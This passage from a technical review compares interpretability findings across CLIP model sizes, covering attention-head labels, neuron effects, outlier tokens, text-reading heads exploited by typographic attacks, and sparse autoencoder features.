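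The weight $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is how much the class token attends to patch $i$. The dot product with a caption splits in the same way. If three heads contribute 0.15, 0.08 and −0.02 to the dot product with "a red car", they contribute 0.21 in total, most of it from the first head.

Gandelsman and colleagues measured which terms matter by replacing them with their average over ImageNet, which removes information specific to the image. They did this for OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14, all trained on LAION-2B. In each model, only the last four attention layers had a large direct effect on accuracy.

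They then named the heads in these layers with an algorithm called TextSpan, which starts from 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT, such as "Image with a red color". The algorithm picks the description whose match with the head's output varies most across images, subtracts that description's direction from both the outputs and the remaining descriptions, and repeats.

The subtraction stops the algorithm from picking near-synonyms. Suppose a head's outputs for four pictures are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and there are three descriptions to choose from:

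| Description | Direction | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (1, 0) | 4.5 | already picked |
| "crimson" | (0.8, 0.6) | 3.06 | 0.18 |
| "triangle" | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first pick is "red". Without subtraction, the second would be "crimson", which adds little. With it, the second is "triangle".

In ViT-L, TextSpan found heads whose top descriptions all concern one property, such as colour, shape, texture, the number of objects, the place where a photograph was taken or letters of the alphabet. Other heads were harder to name, such as one whose top five descriptions included a timekeeping mechanism, Canadian lakes, Andorra and a sports challenge. Such a head may have no single role, its role may be missing from the list of candidate descriptions, or it may make sense only in combination with other heads.

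Replacing the output of each late head in ViT-L with its projection onto 60 descriptions, and averaging out everything else, left ImageNet accuracy at 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the full model. This is limited evidence for the labels, because each head works internally with vectors of 64 entries. Its output can therefore vary in only about 64 directions, and almost any 60 independent directions would cover most of them. The descriptions also preserved more accuracy than the same number of random directions at every number tried, from 10 to 60, which is better evidence for the labels.

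A practical test allows a comparison of sizes. The Waterbirds dataset places water and land birds on water and land backgrounds, and CLIP often mistakes a water bird on land for a land bird. The team removed the direct contributions of the heads they had labelled as concerning location and measured accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background. For comparison, they also removed ten random heads, took the best of five tries and reported that result:

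| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet, feed-forward terms averaged | Waterbirds, full model | Waterbirds, random heads removed | Waterbirds, location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.2% | 67.0% | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.3% | 74.1% | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| ViT-H/14 | 78.0% | 76.3% | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

Neither measure changes steadily with size. Averaging out the feed-forward terms reduces performance most in ViT-B and least in ViT-L. Removing location heads gives better results than removing random ones, by 5 points in ViT-B, 15 in ViT-L and 6 in ViT-H. Location may be harder to isolate in ViT-H's heads, or the labels may suit ViT-L better. After the first results, the team added more descriptions of the patterns they had found, and if those patterns came from ViT-L, the list would favour it. They published a full list of head labels only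 for ViT-L, so readers can't compare the share of heads with a clear role across models.

Larger models also have fewer heads relative to their size. ViT-B has 12 heads per layer, while ViT-L and ViT-H both have 16, so their last four layers contain 48, 64 and 64 heads respectively. Yet ViT-H has twice as many parameters as ViT-L. Bu and Gandelsman argue that CLIP has too few heads for the number of concepts it learns, so each head must represent several. If larger models learn more concepts, this problem should get worse, and smaller units such as neurons would be a better place to look for individual concepts.

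### Following a neuron's effect through later layers

A vision transformer's neurons have little direct effect on the image vector. They matter because later attention heads carry what they write into the class token. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman and colleagues add up these routes. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$:

$$\phi_n(x)=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_h\sum_i\big(p_i\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\big)\,P\,W^{l',h}w_n$$

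The neuron's activation at patch $i$ is $p_i$, and $w_n$ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to a patch when active. Each later head multiplies this contribution by its attention weight and its matrix, and $P$ maps the result into the space shared with text. The sum omits the neuron's effects on later neurons and on later heads' attention weights.

Switching a neuron off and measuring the change in output is simpler, but it can understate the neuron's effect because other parts of the network can compensate. When the team replaced the activations of layer 9 in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 with their averages and let the rest of the network respond, ImageNet accuracy was 52.3%. When they replaced only the contributions in the formula with their averages, accuracy was 29.6%.

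In ViT-B/32, neurons in layers 8 to 10 had the largest effects. Each neuron mattered for fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction could approximate its contribution. The team then approximated each direction by a weighted sum of text vectors. One neuron's top descriptions included a stretch limousine and a pinstriped suit, and its top single words included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet". These lists make it easy to spot neurons that combine several concepts. However, it took 128 descriptions per neuron to come close to the original accuracy, so the few words usually shown for a neuron leave out much of what it contributes.

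The team tested whether the words affected the model's classifications by using them to create misleading images. To get dogs classified as deer, for example, they found words that shared neurons with "deer" and had an image generator draw dogs along with the things those words named. ViT-B/32 classified 22.7% of these dogs as deer, compared with 0.3% when the words came from random neurons. It classified 5.7% of ships made this way as trucks, compared with none when the words came from random neurons. The success rates are mostly low, but they show that at least some of the overlaps between concepts affect CLIP's decisions.

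Gandelsman and colleagues repeated the main measurements on a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION data. Its neurons also had sparse effects that a single direction could approximate. Averaging out any one layer did less damage than in ViT-B/32, and the effects were spread over more layers. Depth alone could explain this, because ViT-L has twice as many layers and each can contribute less. The two models also differ in patch size and training data. A fairer comparison would use LAION-2B models and remove the same fraction of layers from each.

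This method also takes much more computation on a larger model. Measuring the effect of each layer in ViT-L/14 took five days on one A100 GPU, even though the team used only a tenth of ImageNet's validation images for this model. Every neuron has a route through every head in every later layer, so the number of routes grows with depth as well as width.

### Neurons paired with heads in CLIP ResNets

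In CLIP's ResNets, the same decomposition is exact only for the last layer, which feeds directly into the attention pooling. After each block adds its output, the network sets negative values to zero, so the contributions of earlier blocks no longer sum to the result.

Bu and Gandelsman start from the formula for attention pooling, in which the image vector is the sum of $a_i^hz_iW^h$ over heads and positions. Each row of the matrix $W^h$ belongs to one neuron. Call that row $w_{n,h}$ and the neuron's activation at position $i$ $z_{i,n}$. Then $z_iW^h=\sum_n z_{i,n}w_{n,h}$, and regrouping the terms gives

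$$u=\sum_n\sum_h s_{n,h}\,w_{n,h},\qquad s_{n,h}=\sum_i a_i^h\,z_{i,n}$$

The number $s_{n,h}$ is the neuron's average activation, weighted by head $h$'s attention, and it changes with the picture. The vector $w_{n,h}$ is the same for every picture, so a neuron-head pair always contributes along a single direction.

A whole neuron does so only if its numbers for the different heads stay in proportion. Suppose an invented butterfly neuron feeds two heads, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1):

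| Picture | $s$ for head 1 | $s$ for head 2 | Neuron's total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly on a flower | 4 | 2 | (4, 2) |
| Butterfly printed on a dress | 2 | 4 | (2, 4) |

No single direction can reproduce both totals, even though the neuron responds only to butterflies. A neuron that needs several directions is therefore not necessarily polysemantic, since the heads may be attending to different parts of the picture.

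In RN50x16, the neuron described by the words "wings", "butterfly" and "kite" forms a pair with attention head 21. The strongest images for this pair show butterfly-patterned clothing. Its word list includes "butterfly" but nothing about clothing, so the images were needed to find the narrower meaning. In another test, Bu and Gandelsman chose the five pairs closest to the words "yellow" and "convertible". The contributions of these pairs tracked the two properties in a collection of car photographs, with average correlations of 0.85 and 0.71.

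Many neuron-head pairs still respond to unrelated things. Bu and Gandelsman count how many pairs and how many neurons respond most strongly to ten images that closely resemble each other, and find far more pairs than neurons. But RN50x16 has 48 times as many pairs as neurons, so comparing proportions would be fairer than comparing counts.

The number of neuron-head pairs rises quickly with size because wider CLIP ResNets have more neurons and more heads. RN50 has 32 heads and 65,536 pairs, RN50x16 has 48 heads and 147,456 pairs, and RN50x64 has 64 heads and 262,144 pairs. Doubling the width quadruples the number of pairs to name. Many can be ignored, since averaging out the least important 80% in RN50x16 lowered ImageNet accuracy by only about 5 points. That still leaves about 29,500 pairs in that model, nearly ten times its number of neurons.

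### Comparing RN50x16 with RN50x64

Bu and Gandelsman repeated on RN50x64 their test of limiting each neuron to one or a few directions. In both models, they took these directions from the 50 pictures, out of 1,000, to which the neuron contributed most:

| What the model keeps | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0% | 72.8% |
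| Three directions per neuron | 69.7% | 73.3% |
| One direction per neuron-head pair | 70.7% | 73.9% |

The last row follows from the formula. A pair's contribution always lies along one direction, so keeping that direction loses nothing at any size. This makes pairs convenient to label, but it is not evidence that they are easy to interpret.

In the rows for whole neurons, the larger model does lose less. With one direction per neuron, RN50x16 loses 3.8 points and RN50x64 loses 2.9. The losses are 1.7 and 1.1 points with two directions, and 1.0 and 0.6 with three. A single text label may therefore describe the contribution of an average neuron somewhat better in RN50x64 than in RN50x16.

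However, a wider layer could produce this result even if individual neurons were no simpler. Reducing a neuron to one direction introduces an error. If the errors of different neurons are unrelated, they partly cancel, and their combined variance relative to the signal is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. Going from 3,072 neurons to 4,096 would then cut this variance by a quarter. If the loss of accuracy were proportional to the variance, RN50x16's loss of 3.8 points would become 2.85 in RN50x64, where the measured loss is 2.9. The match may be a coincidence, but averaging over more neurons could explain the whole difference.

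Two models also can't establish a trend, because the larger one would lose less accuracy about half the time even if size had no effect. These two differ in more than width, too. Including RN50, RN101 and RN50x4 would help, since five models would fall in exact order of size by chance only once in 120 times. RN50 and RN101 would be especially useful because their last layers have the same number of neurons. If averaging is the explanation, they should lose about the same amount of accuracy despite differing in depth.

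## Outlier tokens and text-reading heads in larger vision transformers

Outlier tokens and text-reading heads in vision transformers are easier to compare across model sizes than concept neurons, because a program can detect them without a person naming a concept. Outlier tokens are patches whose vectors become unusually long, and text-reading heads are attention heads that concentrate on printed words. Researchers have looked for both in several sizes of OpenCLIP.

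### Patches that stop describing themselves

A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a vector called a token, which normally continues to describe that patch. DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers from Meta that learn from images without captions. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of the tokens in the largest DINOv2 model were roughly ten times as long as the rest. These long tokens appeared mostly in plain background areas, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

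To test what these outliers contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens. The models predicted a patch's exact position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token and 22.8% of the time from an outlier. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels. But they were far better for identifying the type of aircraft in a photograph (79.1% accuracy against 17.1%), and slightly better on ImageNet (69.0% against 65.8%). The researchers propose that the transformer learns to recognise patches with little useful information and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

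Among six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest (L, H and g) had outliers, and in the largest they appeared only after a third of training. This suggests that outliers need a large model and long training. But OpenCLIP already had outliers at ViT-B. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on more models and found that OpenCLIP's ViT-B had at least as many outliers as its ViT-H.

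The ViT-B's tokens were also longer overall, but this is weak evidence of how badly outliers affect it. Transformers rescale each token before a layer uses it, so typical token length can differ between models for no important reason. A better way to compare model sizes would be to count the tokens that exceed, say, five times each model's own median length.

The evidence that outliers lose local information is less clear for CLIP than for DINOv2. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B, outliers were better than ordinary tokens for classifying the whole image (69.5% compared with 59.2%) and worse for reconstructing pixels. But the exact position was predicted correctly slightly more often from outliers (8.2% compared with 6.8%), although the wrong predictions were further off. Even ordinary tokens in this model apparently keep little information about position.

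### The neurons that create outliers

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 to the feed-forward network of layer 6. They averaged the activations of its neurons over 1,000 images and found fewer than ten that were consistently high on outlier patches. Maps of these neurons' activity matched the positions of the outliers almost exactly. The team called them register neurons and tested their role by moving the outliers:

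1. The program finds the outliers in a set of images by their length.
2. It averages each neuron's activation over those patches, searching the layers before the outliers appear, and keeps the ten neurons with the highest averages.
3. On a new image, it copies each of these neurons' highest activation to a chosen patch and sets the neuron to zero everywhere else.

If a register neuron's activations on four patches are 0, 9, 0 and 1, choosing the last patch changes them to 0, 0, 0 and 9. In the experiments, the outlier then appeared on the chosen patch and drew the class token's attention to it. The team could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. Changing random neurons in the same way had little effect, so the results are good evidence that the register neurons determine where outliers form.

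Jiang and colleagues also moved the outliers from image patches to an extra blank token. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3% for ViT-B/16 and 76.4% for ViT-L/14. When they instead set the register neurons to zero, ViT-B/16's accuracy fell by about 20%. CLIP's accuracy therefore seems to depend on the outliers, but not on their being in image patches.

Register neurons respond on plain background patches, so someone who names neurons from the natural images that activate them most might call one a "sky" or "wall" neuron, even though its main function is unrelated to either. Ten such neurons are only 0.3% of the 3,072 in a ViT-B layer, too few to noticeably change the share of neurons that people find interpretable.

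### Misleading heatmaps

Outliers do more damage to heatmaps, which show where a model attends in an image. Suppose an image has 196 patches and the class token gives four outliers a weight of 0.2 each. The other 192 patches share the remaining 0.2. If 20 patches of a dog get 0.005 each, the 172 background patches get about 0.0006 each. If the heatmap shows 0.2 as full brightness, the dog appears at 2.5% brightness and is practically invisible. If the outliers move to an extra token that the heatmap leaves out, the dog becomes the brightest area, nearly nine times as bright as the background.

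Outliers can also cause problems when researchers mark the part of each exemplar that activated a neuron. An outlier on a patch of sky may contain the information that the picture shows a dog. A dog neuron could then respond there, and the marked area would be sky even though the picture is a correct example.

Removing outliers doesn't guarantee a useful map. Baxevanakis and colleagues found bright spots in DINOv2's attention maps on patches whose token vectors were not unusually long. Darcet and colleagues eliminated the outliers by training transformers from the start with extra tokens called registers. The score of an algorithm that finds objects from patch features then rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 on one collection of photographs, but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% with an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. Outliers may therefore not be the main obstacle to locating objects with CLIP.

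MaskCLIP, another method for locating objects, performs poorly even on a small model. It skips the attention step in CLIP's last layer and compares each patch directly with the caption. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) tested such methods by placing four photographs in a grid and measuring the share of the heatmap that fell on the photograph matching a word. A random map scores 0.25. With one object in the caption, MaskCLIP scored 0.30 on CLIP's ViT-B/16, while two methods based on attention and gradients scored 0.77 and 0.71.

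On MetaCLIP-2's much larger ViT-H/14, those two methods scored 0.84 and 0.76. The main comparison has no MaskCLIP score for that model. MaskCLIP is already close to random on ViT-B/16, so an unreadable MaskCLIP map from a larger encoder would not be evidence that size caused the failure.

Baniecki and colleagues also measured how MaskCLIP's heatmap changes when a word is added to the caption. The map of these changes scored 0.86 on ViT-B/16. The original heatmap therefore probably contains the right information, but a pattern that changes little with the caption hides it. Outlier tokens could cause part of that pattern. Rerunning MaskCLIP with the outliers moved to an extra token would test this.

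### Finding the heads that read

Moving outliers can also hide part of an image from CLIP. Jiang and colleagues placed them over misleading words and report that this improved robustness to typographic attacks by 43%. A typographic attack adds a word to a picture to change what the model recognises, such as a note reading "iPod" stuck on an apple. Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that such attacks on RN50x4 could succeed up to 97% of the time while changing only about 7% of the pixels. The model's multimodal neurons help explain this weakness because they also respond to written words.

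In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this weakness in OpenCLIP's vision transformers. They added wrong class names to photographs and trained linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and one the word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the word probe was over 99% accurate at every model size from ViT-B to ViT-bigG.

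Attention heads carry that information to the class token. To find the responsible ones, the team put text in the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs and gave each head $h$ a score:

$$T_h=\text{average over images of}\;\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{text}}a_i^h}{\sum_{i}a_i^h}$$

Here $a_i^h$ is the class token's attention to patch $i$ in head $h$, and the sums exclude the class token's attention to itself. If a head's attention is 0.45 on the text, 0.15 on the other patches and 0.40 on the class token, its score is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. A head that attended equally to all patches in a 14 by 14 grid would score 0.14.

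The highest-scoring head in ViT-B is in layer 6. It usually attends more to patches when a picture contains text. For a random pair of pictures, one with added text and one without, its attention to patches is higher for the one with added text about 89% of the time. Some of the apparent mistakes were ordinary photographs with watermarks or copyright notices, which the head had detected correctly.

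Hufe and colleagues then switched heads off in order of their scores. They kept a head off only if this improved accuracy on the attacked photographs, and they stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by a full percentage point. The attacks also grew weaker when they reduced these heads' attention to the patches and stronger when they increased it, so the heads help cause the errors rather than merely attending to the text.

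### Switching them off at each size

The table shows zero-shot accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes, and how well each model picked the right word for a picture of text from a short list:

| OpenCLIP model | Heads switched off | Ordinary photographs | With misleading words | With misleading words, heads off | Word reading, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
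| ViT-L | 29 | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-g | 29 | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

Switching off a few heads recovered about 72% of the accuracy lost to the attack in four of the models and 60% in ViT-g. Accuracy on ordinary photographs changed by less than 0.7 points at every size. Word-reading accuracy fell by about half in ViT-B and ViT-L, but by between a fifth and a little over a quarter in the three largest models.

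Larger models might spread text reading over more heads, but the search may also have missed some. Hufe and colleagues list 288 heads for ViT-L and 576 for ViT-bigG, or 12 per layer. These models have 16 per layer, for totals of 384 and 768. If only the listed totals are wrong, the only effect is that the selected heads make up a smaller fraction than reported, such as 3.4% instead of 4.5% in ViT-bigG. If the search covered only 12 heads per layer, it missed a quarter of the heads in every model except ViT-B.

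A later search, reported in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), found more heads to switch off. The team split the output of each late head into features and collected the images that activated each feature most. The images for an object feature resembled one another, while those for a text feature had little in common except print, such as product labels, book covers and watermarks. The team therefore switched off heads whose features had unusually dissimilar images, which requires no labels. In ViT-L and ViT-H, the text-reading heads included numbers 13 and 14, counting from zero, which a search of the first 12 heads would miss.

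On photographs of objects with misleading sticky notes, this method reached 86.2% accuracy with ViT-B, ViT-H and ViT-g, 83.1% with ViT-bigG and 70.0% with ViT-L. It beat the results Hufe and colleagues reported for their own method by 1 percentage point for ViT-B, 9 for ViT-L and 14 to 19 for the three largest models. The two teams' procedures differed somewhat and the test has fewer than 200 images, but gaps this large suggest that Hufe and colleagues' search missed important text-reading heads in the larger models.

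However, the rule based on dissimilar images was less precise in larger models. Liu and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of switching each one off alone, then compared this ranking with their rule's. The rank correlation was 0.71 for ViT-B/16 and 0.40 for ViT-H/14. In ViT-bigG, the selected heads improved accuracy under attack by 12.8 points, barely more than the best of 20 random sets of heads (12.6 points), and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 3.3 points. Scoring heads by how strongly text supports their features worked better in that model, improving accuracy under attack by 18.0 points and lowering it on ordinary photographs by about 0.6.

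### What the heads respond to

Liu and colleagues also tested whether these heads respond specifically to words or to anything placed along the edge of a picture. They replaced the words with scrambled letter shapes, a texture, a solid block or a blank border, and ranked the heads again. Scrambled letters gave nearly the same ranking as real words in ViT-B/16 (a correlation of 0.98) and a similar one in ViT-H/14 (0.79), so the heads seem to respond to the appearance of print, whether or not it spells anything.

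In ViT-B/16, a blank or solid border predicted which heads mattered almost as well as real words did, with correlations of about 0.55 and 0.57. In ViT-H/14, the correlation was at most 0.18 for borders without text, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 for printed text. The smaller model's text-reading heads may also respond to borders, while the larger model's may be more specific to text. This is one of the few direct signs that a component becomes more specialised with size, but it comes from only two models.

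The team also reports scores for its example text features, where a score of 1 means that only patches with text support the feature. The scores rose from 0.92 in ViT-B/16 to 0.99 in ViT-bigG. These examples were the highest-scoring features in the selected heads. A larger model has more features to choose from, so its highest score would tend to be higher even if its typical text feature were no more specific.

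### Whether larger models are easier to mislead

Among the undefended models, vulnerability to misleading words increases with size up to ViT-g, then drops at ViT-bigG. Misleading words lowered accuracy by 27 points for ViT-B, 28 for ViT-L, 30 for ViT-H, 37 for ViT-g and 23 for ViT-bigG. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on a separate collection of 1,000 typographic attacks, where accuracy fell from 56.4% for ViT-B/16 to 50.2% for ViT-g, then rose to 60.9% for ViT-bigG.

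The models' ranking varies among the smaller collections. On one with 110 photographs, ViT-B/16 scored 59.1% and ViT-bigG 50.0%, but with so few images, each figure has a margin of error of about 9 points. On the sticky-note photographs, ViT-g did best and ViT-H worst.

Larger models recognise objects better, which should help them resist a misleading word, but they also tend to read better, which could give the word more influence. In the word-reading test, accuracy rose from 55.5% for ViT-B to 74.8% for ViT-bigG with no heads switched off. Which effect is stronger may depend on the training run as well as on model size.

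The 97% success rate on RN50x4 is a poor baseline for these results because it is the highest rate for an attack aimed at a chosen label, whereas the later tests measure average accuracy with many different words. Running the same attacks on all five of OpenAI's ResNets would show whether RN50x4 was unusually vulnerable to them for its size.

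## Sparse autoencoder features in CLIP models of different sizes

Some concepts that CLIP recognises, such as San Francisco in RN50x4, seem to have no neuron of their own, so inspecting neurons one at a time will miss them. Researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn many directions from the encoder's activations, and inspect those directions instead.

### Evidence that features overlap in CLIP

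In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) looked for superposition in ViT-L/14. They made 500 simple images, each containing one to five objects of varying shape, colour and position. For each unit, they took the 30 images that activated it most and counted how often each of the 16 possible properties appeared. One unit in layer 16 responded to circles, squares and pink, but was mostly inactive for an image containing only a triangle.

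The units were the 1,024 outputs of each layer's feed-forward network, not its 4,096 hidden units. Like the keys and queries of attention, these outputs don't each pass through a nonlinear function, so mixed responses are less surprising in them than in hidden units. A unit that responds to circles and squares could also be detecting a property that those shapes share and triangles lack.

The team then found that pairs of properties with a higher overlap score had image vectors that were closer together and easier to confuse, though the correlation was weak. However, the score adds up how strongly units respond to either property. Two units that each respond equally to red and to squares get a total of 2, but so do one unit that responds only to red and another that responds only to squares. Since the score can't distinguish shared units from separate ones, the correlation is poor evidence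 that superposition causes CLIP's mistakes.

### How a TopK autoencoder works

An SAE processes one vector at a time, such as the final image vector or the vector of a single patch between two layers. Call this vector $x$ and let it have $d$ entries. The TopK version, which *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied to CLIP's ViT-B/16 and two other transformers, does the following:

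1. It subtracts a learned offset $b$ from $x$ and multiplies the result by a learned matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$. This gives one score for each of $f$ features.
2. It keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
3. It multiplies the remaining scores by a second matrix, $W_{\text{dec}}$, whose columns are the directions of the features, and adds the offset back.

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b,\qquad L=|x-\hat x|^2$$

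Training needs no labels. It adjusts the matrices and the offset to make the reconstruction $\hat x$ as close as possible to $x$. Because only $k$ features can contribute to each vector, the SAE reconstructs vectors best when each direction accounts for a large part of some of them. Researchers hope these directions correspond to things people recognise, but the loss doesn't require it.

For example, return to the two units that store three features 120 degrees apart, and let the features be dogs at (1, 0), pianos at (−0.5, 0.87) and bridges at (−0.5, −0.87). Let the encoder and decoder use these same directions, with an offset of zero:

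| Picture | $x$ | Scores for dog, piano, bridge | Features kept | $\hat x$ | Share of $x$ unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | (−0.9, 1.8) | −0.9, 2.0, −1.1 | Piano ($k=1$) | (−1.0, 1.74) | 0.4% |
| Dog beside a piano | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, −2 | Dog and piano ($k=2$) | (0.5, 0.87) | 25% |

The piano activates both units, but the SAE represents it with one feature. In the second picture, the SAE finds the right two features but gives each a strength of 1 instead of 2, because their directions partly cancel. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, so feature directions can interfere much less.

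Using more features per image (a larger $k$) makes an SAE's reconstructions more accurate but its descriptions less simple. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on the image vectors of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels. The SAE explained 31% of the variance with one feature per image, 67% with 20, and 75% with 50.

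### Dictionary size, dead features and splitting

The list of learned directions is called a dictionary, and the ratio $f/d$ is its expansion factor. ViT-L/14's image vector has 768 entries, so an expansion factor of 8 gives 6,144 features.

Some of these features may be dead, meaning they never activate. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, counted dead features on their training pictures for TopK SAEs of three sizes, all with $k=64$. They found 335 among 6,144 features (5%), 2,079 among 12,288 (17%) and 9,347 among 24,576 (38%). Quadrupling the dictionary multiplied the number of working features by only about 2.6. The largest SAE was also trained for 20 epochs instead of 30, which may have added to its dead features. None of these SAEs had any dead features on ImageNet, so the count depends heavily on how and where one checks.

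A common remedy adds a second term to the loss. The program takes the error left by the main reconstruction, $\varepsilon=x-\hat x$, and asks the dead features to reconstruct it:

$$L=|x-\hat x|^2+\alpha\,|\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon|^2$$

Here $\hat\varepsilon$ is the dead features' reconstruction. Including it in the loss gives these features a gradient, so training can make them useful. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* sets $\alpha$ to 1/32 and uses up to 256 dead features at a time.

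A larger dictionary can also cause feature splitting. A small SAE may have a single feature for dogs, while a larger SAE trained on the same vectors may have separate features for poodles, terriers and sheepdogs. The images that activate the poodle feature look more alike than those that activate the dog feature, so the larger SAE's features seem easier to interpret even though the CLIP encoder is the same.

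A related problem is feature absorption. Describing a poodle as "dog" plus "poodle" uses two of the $k$ available features. The SAE can use only one by including the dog direction in the poodle feature, but then the dog feature doesn't activate for poodles. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) reproduced this in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data whose true features they knew. In an ordinary SAE with 20 features, the general features failed to activate when their more specific versions did.

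Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to prevent this by requiring small parts of the dictionary to work alone. In the version that Pach and colleagues used, the first $m$ features must reconstruct the vector without help from the rest, for several values of $m$:

$$L=\sum_{m}|x-\hat x_{1:m}|^2$$

With 3,072 features, the values of $m$ are 192, 576, 1,344 and 3,072. The first 192 features have to cover every picture, so they should represent broad concepts and leave finer ones to later features. On photographs of plants and animals, features in the last group corresponded to narrower biological categories on average than those in the first, although the second group's categories were the broadest.

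Zaigrajew and colleagues nest the number of active features instead. Their SAE reconstructs each vector with its 64 strongest features, then with progressively more, up to the whole dictionary, and adds up the errors. One variant gives more weight to the reconstructions with fewer features.

### Whether features are easier to understand than neurons

The most direct evidence comes from blind ratings in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. Raters saw 640 visualisations per layer, drawn at random from SAE features and raw neurons, without knowing which was which. Each visualisation showed the images and patches that activated the unit most, along with class labels. Raters said whether they could interpret it, with "yes" scored as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The authors rated the units first, then recruited 16 students with no specialised knowledge of the field,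 who each spent about two hours on the task.

Both the authors and the students rated features as significantly more interpretable than neurons in every layer. Their agreement makes it less likely that the result reflects the authors' expectations. Scores were generally higher in early and late layers than in the middle, where some features represented things like the narrow space between two objects. However, the "neurons" appear to be entries of the vectors passed between layers, so the advantage over feed-forward hidden units could be smaller. The work covers a classifier, CLIP and DINOv2, all at ViT-B size, so it does not compare sizes.

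The same work tested how well small sets of neurons or SAE features account for each model's classifications. On average across sets of different sizes, features recovered 82% of CLIP's behaviour and neurons recovered 32%. The feature sets could also include the SAE's reconstruction error, which contains everything the SAE failed to capture, so part of the difference may not come from the features.

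Pach and colleagues replaced human raters with an automatic monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a unit are. They rescaled each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1 and used a second vision model to measure the similarity $s_{nm}$ of every pair of images. The score is the average similarity, weighted by how strongly both images activate the unit:

$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n\,a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n\,a_m}$$

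(The paper prints the number of pairs as the denominator. A feature that seldom activates could then never score close to 1, as some did, so the published scores must be weighted averages.)

To check the score, 71 people answered 1,000 questions, each answered three times. For each question, they saw the 16 images that activated each of two units most strongly and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority answer matched the score in about 80% of cases. Agreement was 56%, close to chance, when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and exceeded 90% when they differed by more than 0.5.

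The table shows the scores of Matryoshka SAEs on ViT-L/14's image vector, with 20 active features per image and a DINOv2 model measuring similarity:

| Expansion factor | Features | Variance explained | Average score | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SAE | 768 | 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 and 0.01 |
| 1 | 768 | 66.8% | 0.16 | 0.01 and 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,536 | 71.6% | 0.20 | 0.01 and 0.91 |
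| 4 | 3,072 | 74.1% | 0.23 | −0.03 and 0.89 |
| 8 | 6,144 | 76.0% | 0.22 | −0.05 and 0.93 |
| 16 | 12,288 | 77.6% | 0.19 | −0.07 and 0.91 |
| 64 | 49,152 | 78.2% | 0.13 | −0.12 and 1.00 |

Even with an expansion factor of 1, which gives as many features as raw entries, the features score far higher. Pach and colleagues conclude that sparsity itself separates concepts, regardless of any increase in the number of features. But the raw entries all have nearly the same score (0.0135, with a standard deviation of 0.0002), which suggests that the score doesn't capture differences between them.

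The likely reason is that raw entries are active to some degree for almost every image. Suppose two parrots have a similarity of 0.9, and all other pairs of images have a similarity of 0:

| Unit | Parrot A | Parrot B | Phone | Ruler | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Raw entry | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.42 |

Both units respond most strongly to parrots, but the phone halves the raw entry's score. With 50,000 images, the thousands of medium activations outweigh the strongest ones, and the score approaches the similarity between two random images.

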